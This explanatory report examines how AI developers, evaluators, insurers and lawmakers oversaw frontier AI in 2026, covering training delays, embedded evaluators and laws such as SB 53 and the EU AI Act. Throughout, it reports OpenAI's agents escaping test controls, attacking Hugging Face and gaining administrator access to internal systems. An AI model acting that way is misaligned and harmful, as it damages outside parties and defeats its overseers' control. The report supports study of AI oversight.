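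Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January to improve the security around its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on better ones.

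Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it says its model probably understates the effect a little (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

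The estimate is so low because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay with the models they already have, then use those improvements in the next training run. The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of AI that far exceeds human ability by 37 days. Both estimates come from the same model, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm either one.

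The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so it has reason to see small steps as inadequate. Its low estimate still makes sense, but the delay could have improved safety by more than 2 or 3 days' worth, because six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The estimate suggests that Anthropic gave up less of its position in the race than "six weeks" implies.

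### Why the companies slowed down

OpenAI's pauses are the easiest to explain, because each followed an incident. Axios reported in July that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Pausing after an incident fits the commercial reasons for safety, since a public accident makes it more expensive to continue. The pauses are less encouraging about prevention, because the employees' warnings months earlier had not led OpenAI to slow down.

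OpenAI may have had other motives too, though none of them rules out a real safety concern. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11, Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. This came after public warnings from former researchers and a series of resignations. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers, which would offset some of the cost, but there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for that reason. It announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump, so it may also have wanted to look responsible in Washington.

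In the case of Anthropic's delay, the company denies that it had any incident of its own or any credible concern about one. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was improving itself as his two reasons for wanting a slower pace, so an accident at a competitor seems to have influenced Anthropic through its leaders' beliefs. Conviction is a plausible explanation because Amodei had argued for a slower pace in September, before the delay. In June, however, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's proposal for a global slowdown was "a genuine call to slow down", as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The November delay counts against the strongest version of that criticism, since Anthropic acted without waiting for a global agreement. But Amodei still describes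 stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

The prospect of a law may also have mattered. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed federal legislation, and he presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first step toward complying with it. This is consistent with Anthropic acting early to shape a law it expects. But its voluntary wait of 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei's proposed law would require at first.

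Commercial interest is the hardest motive to judge. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a delay might have alarmed investors. Instead, the shares rose about 8% in early trading, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes. One morning's price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else, but it suggests that the delay was less commercially damaging than the executives' earlier remarks about unilateral commitments might lead one to expect.

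In February 2026, Anthropic declined to promise that it would pause if its competitors did not, but nine months later it postponed a major training run without them. OpenAI had also stopped alone. Companies in this race can therefore tolerate at least a short delay, but they have not shown that they would accept a long one, or any delay that let a rival overtake them. A company that slows down without having promised to can also speed up again without breaking a commitment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions".

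### Whether total spending fell

A developer can rush its tests and weaken its promises while investing more in safety. Suppose it once had 10 people test a model for 10 weeks, and now has 40 people test a new one for three. Testing takes 70% less time, but the total work rises from 100 person-weeks to 120. Readers therefore can't tell how much a company spent from a report that its testing time fell from months to days. Whether the new model is better tested depends on whether the extra people can find problems that used to emerge only in the seventh or eighth week.

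The slowdowns of 2026 probably increased safety investment for a while. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. Olson's count that March implied only about 170 full-time safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, so the transfer was large even allowing for Anthropic's rapid growth since then. It isn't known how long those employees will stay on safety projects, or how much computing power was moved with them. OpenAI also moved resources, but gave no figure that can be compared with its spending before the attack on Hugging Face.

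The published figures are too sparse to show how a company's safety spending changes when a competitor releases a major model. A company could spend more on safety every year and still spend less than it would have without rivals, and outsiders would see only the increase.

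## Could auditors, an industry body or insurers replace a statute?

Outsiders would have to guess less about a company's safety work if people they trusted could inspect it. Private auditors could do this without waiting for Congress. An industry body could set common standards, and insurers could charge careless companies more.

### The case for private oversight

Most people who know how frontier models fail work for AI companies or small specialist nonprofits. A federal agency would have to compete for them with employers that pay far more. Private standards are also easier to revise than statutes. Anthropic found some of the thresholds in its 2023 safety framework too ambiguous and rewrote them. If Congress had copied the original thresholds into a statute, companies might have had to follow them until Congress amended it.

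Private oversight can start quickly too. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and by mid-October six evaluators had access to Anthropic's systems.

Supporters also worry that large companies will shape government rules to exclude small ones. A reporting system that costs $10 million a year is a minor expense for a developer that spends $10 billion, but it could bankrupt a startup with 20 employees. A startup can opt out of a voluntary scheme it can't afford.

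In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the September accord's route to self-regulation "in many ways a positive step". He added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The arguments about knowledge and speed are strong. The argument about small companies is weaker, because large companies can write private rules as well as lobby for public ones. If customers or insurers start requiring a private certificate, a startup effectively has to get one, and it has no elected representative to complain to about the terms.

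### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. But the point is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

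Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and is funded by donations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on October 15. METR had already run a pilot in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

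Anthropic's terms for METR, a third-party evaluator, are generous by the industry's standards. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture, though it may share architectural details if they matter to a risk assessment. It encourages its staff to share everything else with the evaluators, as they would with a colleague working on alignment. The six work separately from the rest of METR to keep secrets from reaching other developers.

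Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR can publicly describe the access it had and say whether it considers a redaction justified.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors, each with a more limited task:

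- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
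- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of them.

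The terms of METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI differ in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no compensation | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What evaluators can see | Most of what Anthropic's risk team sees | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
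| Who decides on further access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the company can redact | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators cannot publish | Information that Anthropic redacts | Redacted information, and any results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because embedded evaluators are most useful for finding problems before release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on the report, but customers and legislators will not see the unredacted version. Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

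OpenAI also restricts Apollo's conversations with employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

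OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks and any extension requires a new agreement, so OpenAI can let the pilot end rather than dismiss an assessor it dislikes. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI has so far kept Altman's promise.

### What the evaluators have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that outside scrutiny can improve a company's safety case. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Anthropic had cited a staff survey with too small a sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise its report.

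Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything in it. Anthropic removed nothing, although the review was unflattering. As 春夏冬 summarizes, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Examples that Anthropic had kept private made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

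The next assessment was harder for the public to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than it had described in October, but METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers must largely trust METR's judgment on both points.

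A more basic problem, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might escape human control. A financial auditor, by contrast, can compare a company's accounts with established accounting standards. AI companies also do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify. METR can find errors in an argument, as it did in May, but it cannot certify that a model is safe.

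Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will, and METR's staff are too close to the AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR's reviews so far do not look lenient, so the objection about social ties is not decisive. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot make it buy a better monitoring system or delay a release.

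### Who should pay the auditor?

Refusing companies' money protects METR's independence but limits its work to what donors will fund. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies do supply access and tokens, the units by which they measure use of their models. Reviews can take considerable work. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reviewed the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and sent more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

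Commercial auditors can grow faster. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Each company's yearly investment would be close to the roughly $250 million a year that Anthropic's 6% figure implies for safety computing. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government to pay evaluators, but neither source of money exists yet.

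Experimental evidence from another industry supports that preference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

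Gujarat's pollution regulator required the factory audits and could punish violators, so honest reports had consequences. AI developers in the White House accord have until December 31 to hire auditors of their own choosing. An auditor who expects to be replaced after a harsh report is tempted to write a lenient one, as were the auditors that Gujarat's factories selected.

### An industry body

An industry body could reduce this problem by setting one standard for every company. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerages, with "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" testing of frontier models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models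 before deployment by mid-September. CNN had reported that Hassabis' essay prompted the talks. Elon Musk separately suggested that rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, test each other's models.

An industry body could ease the race described by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, because a company would lose less by waiting for tests that its rivals also had to pass. The effect would depend on what happened to companies that failed the tests or refused to take them.

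The American chemical industry tried regulating itself with almost no penalties. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but for years no outsider checked whether they complied. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using federal data on toxic releases from about 3,600 plants. Companies that polluted more for their type of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

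Companies that choose to join may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and found that the program raised pollution from members' plants by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But they also found, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), that membership made accidents about 69% less likely.

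The two results may differ because an explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its plant, while toxic releases mostly harm the neighbors. If so, an AI industry body without penalties might help members avoid embarrassing product failures but do little about misuse that hurts outsiders. Ordinary pollution law applied to the chemical companies throughout, but no public authority enforced the Responsible Care codes.

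### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging precedent. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The grades are not public, but the utilities' chief executives learn them in front of each other.

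*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) used interviews and internal documents to study how this worked. As the title suggests, each utility believed that another's accident could shut down the whole industry. This fear was not always enough to make a utility improve, though. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the board of the utility, whose two top executives soon left.

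The private inspectors knew the plant well and identified the trouble early, but the utility changed course only after a public authority stopped its business. INPO's contribution to the industry's later safety record is difficult to estimate because every US operator was a member and federal rules changed at the same time.

AI developers also suffer from each other's accidents. The attack on Hugging Face was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slower pace. But most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors, so an AI equivalent of INPO would find it harder to get members to share what they know.

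### The financial self-regulator

FINRA writes rules for its member brokerages, inspects them, imposes fines and can bar people from the industry. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA's power comes from a 1938 statute in which Congress authorized self-regulatory associations for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

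Even so, a compulsory regulator with powers to fine and expel can leave many offenders in business. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records on all registered US advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. The study cannot show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA.

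The courts also limit what such a body can do alone. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with comparable powers would therefore need a statute to make membership compulsory and an agency to supervise it. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI create a body by agreement, it will resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA, at least at first, because a member that disliked a test result could leave.

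### What insurers can price

Insurance could reward safety without an inspector or a rulebook. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of insurance against damage claims. If the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full loss at 2%, it must charge at least $20 million a year to cover expected claims. If a safeguard halves that chance, the minimum falls to $10 million. The developer then has a financial reason to adopt the safeguard if it costs less than $10 million a year.

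This works only if the insurer can estimate both chances. Car insurers can base their estimates on millions of past accidents, but there has never been an AI catastrophe of the kind that worries frontier researchers. If experts' estimates for the same model range from 0.1% to 5%, the minimum premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million, and the discount for a safeguard would be largely guesswork. Better evaluations would help, but Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

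Many AI losses may also occur at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so premiums from many homes pay for the few that burn, but a fault in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

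Insurers may be unable to cover the largest losses. For the $50 billion company with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, full cover would cost at least $10 billion a year, which would make the $1 billion safeguard worth buying. But $1 trillion is roughly the surplus of the US property and casualty insurance industry, the money it holds beyond what it expects to pay out. And because the company can lose no more than $50 billion, it would buy that much cover only if a law required it.

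Governments have stepped in when private insurers faced similar problems. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident. Nuclear operators must now buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each large plant site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law limits their liability beyond that amount. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. This gives operators a financial reason to improve, but the arrangement depends on inspectors who grade every plant by a common standard.

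### Expertise and the public interest

Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-regulation is not enough, and stresses the need to ensure that AI companies consider the public interest in their decisions. This is a good reply to the argument from expertise. A company and its auditor might agree that a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, but they cannot determine from their technical knowledge whether the public should bear that risk.

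Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed include measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems that evaluators find. A contract between a developer and its evaluator could include all of these, but the developer would have to agree to them and could refuse to renew it.

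Supporters of private oversight are right that Congress would struggle to write good technical tests and keep them current, but a statute could leave the choice of tests to specialists. It could require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, and it could create a common fund to pay them and give a public agency the power to act on their findings. It could exempt small developers. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, since it aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

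## Do binding laws and lawsuits change what developers do?

Some binding laws already apply to US developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, the European Union can fine companies that manage serious risks badly, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. These laws have made companies disclose more to the public and regulators. It is harder to establish whether they have led to more safety work.

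### The problem of inference

The best way to measure a law's effect is to compare companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't cover. That is impossible for a federal safety law, because no US developer is covered by one. Researchers instead have to compare companies before and after a state or foreign law, compare jurisdictions, or look for differences between companies.

Developers' behavior can change after a law passes for reasons other than the law. In the 15 months after California enacted SB 53, models became much better at hacking, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. A company that tightened its security during that time could have been responding to any of these events. Companies also prepare for a law before it takes effect, so comparing December 2025 with January 2026 would miss part of SB 53's impact.

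Comparing jurisdictions is difficult because a developer usually sells the same model in many places. If OpenAI tests a model more thoroughly to satisfy European law, its American customers get that model too. European and American practice would then look identical even if the law had a large effect.

Comparing companies that face different requirements can be very informative when there are enough companies. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts after a 1998 federal rule required annual reports on water quality. Only the larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. They estimated that this requirement cut those suppliers' violations of drinking water standards by 30% to 44%. SB 53 also has a size threshold, but a similar comparison would be less informative because only a handful of companies train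 frontier models, and those below the threshold differ from those above it in many other ways.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. DLA Piper predicted in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

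A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If the developer changes the framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. This requirement addresses one complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that companies had weakened their frameworks without explaining why. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

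All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some urgent cases. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report later. Developers also must not prevent employees from disclosing a danger to public safety, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, and most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report it. California could reply that the agents' evasion of controls fits the deception category. Even if the state won,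 the public might not learn much, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The state's emergency office will publish anonymized totals from 2027.

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable. If a large developer promises to run a certain test before release and then skips it, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million. The attorney general can also penalize a company for misleading statements about whether it followed its framework. Companies can therefore be fined in 2026 for breaking promises that were voluntary in 2025, although the state did not decide what those promises should be.

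This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to write weaker ones. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Phrases such as "may consider" would be especially hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the group believed OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI interpreted the wording differently and said it had complied with the law.

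A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it weakened that policy's pause commitment.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The smallest developer that the large-developer rules cover has $500 million in annual revenue, or about $42 million a month. A one-month delay to its main product could cost it as much as 42 violations fined at the maximum rate.

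### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Companies may have started to prepare, although there is no evidence yet of how they behave with the law in force.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. A new office in New York's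 Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

The ban would have required courts to decide how much risk was unreasonable, which is hard when researchers have no settled way to measure some of the risks. But it was the part of the act most likely to make a company hold back a dangerous model. Congress could still override both states' laws.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

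These duties are broad, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. A company that signs agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

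| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in some urgent cases | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
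| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

For a developer with $40 billion in annual sales, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, equal to 1,200 maximum fines under SB 53. The Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, its spokesman said in September, according to the German news report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

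The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI had already notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their models' attacks on other organizations, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office asked, for example, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

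In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

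Whether the Act covers the attacks is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models escaped during tests, so a literal reading of the exemption seems to protect the companies. But under the Act's preamble, developers of models with systemic risk should manage that risk throughout a model's life. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

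The companies' defense is stronger for a model they never sell. If a company sells the model, or already sells closely related ones, the Commission can more plausibly argue that poor containment shows poor risk management. A decision against the Commission would leave a large gap, because some of the most serious incidents have happened during tests.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Liability, unlike these statutes, usually applies after an accident, when a court decides whether a company should pay. The company takes precautions beforehand because it fears having to pay. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with rules that set precautions in advance. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after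 someone has been harmed. Regulation is better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when it is likely to escape a lawsuit.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets could cause an accident that does $40 billion of damage. Without a safeguard, the chance of an accident is 10%. A basic safeguard costs $0.3 billion and lowers the chance to 5%, while a strong one costs $0.8 billion and lowers it to 2%. The table gives the cost of each choice in billions of dollars, including the safeguard.

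| Safeguard | Cost to everyone | Cost to the firm if victims always win | Cost to the firm if victims win half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Basic | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Strong | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The strong safeguard is best for society because it brings the expected damage down to $0.8 billion. But the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so it prefers the basic safeguard even if victims always win. If victims win only half the time, it prefers no safeguard. A firm that could pay the full $40 billion and expected to do so would choose the strong safeguard.

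A regulator could require the strong safeguard, but it may not know how well the safeguard works for each developer. If the strong safeguard reduced the chance of an accident only to 4.5% at another firm, the total cost there would be $2.6 billion, and the basic safeguard would be the better choice. Shavell therefore recommended using both regulation and lawsuits. A rule can require the basic safeguard everywhere, and the threat of lawsuits can push firms to go further if they know they need more and can afford the damages.

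For an incident like the Hugging Face attack, liability should work fairly well. Investigators could trace the agents to OpenAI, which knows more about its test environments than any regulator, and OpenAI is rich enough to pay for damage on that scale. None of this is likely to be true of an engineered epidemic that kills millions of people. Victims might never learn which model helped the attacker, and no developer could compensate them.

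SB 53 lets each company set its own standard, so it is not quite the kind of regulation Shavell had in mind. The law avoids relying on a poorly informed regulator, but it doesn't guarantee even the basic safeguard.

### The suits over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over an attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of the company's agents. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents in the complaint, including one in which agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, among them the one that stores its passwords.

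According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI said that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack.

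Bonta's two main claims rest on general laws rather than SB 53's penalties. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. Even if a promise is too vague to enforce under SB 53, it may still be deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law if it gives the public a false impression.

The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The order would probably affect safety work most directly, because a judge could require specific safeguards and punish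 OpenAI for ignoring them.

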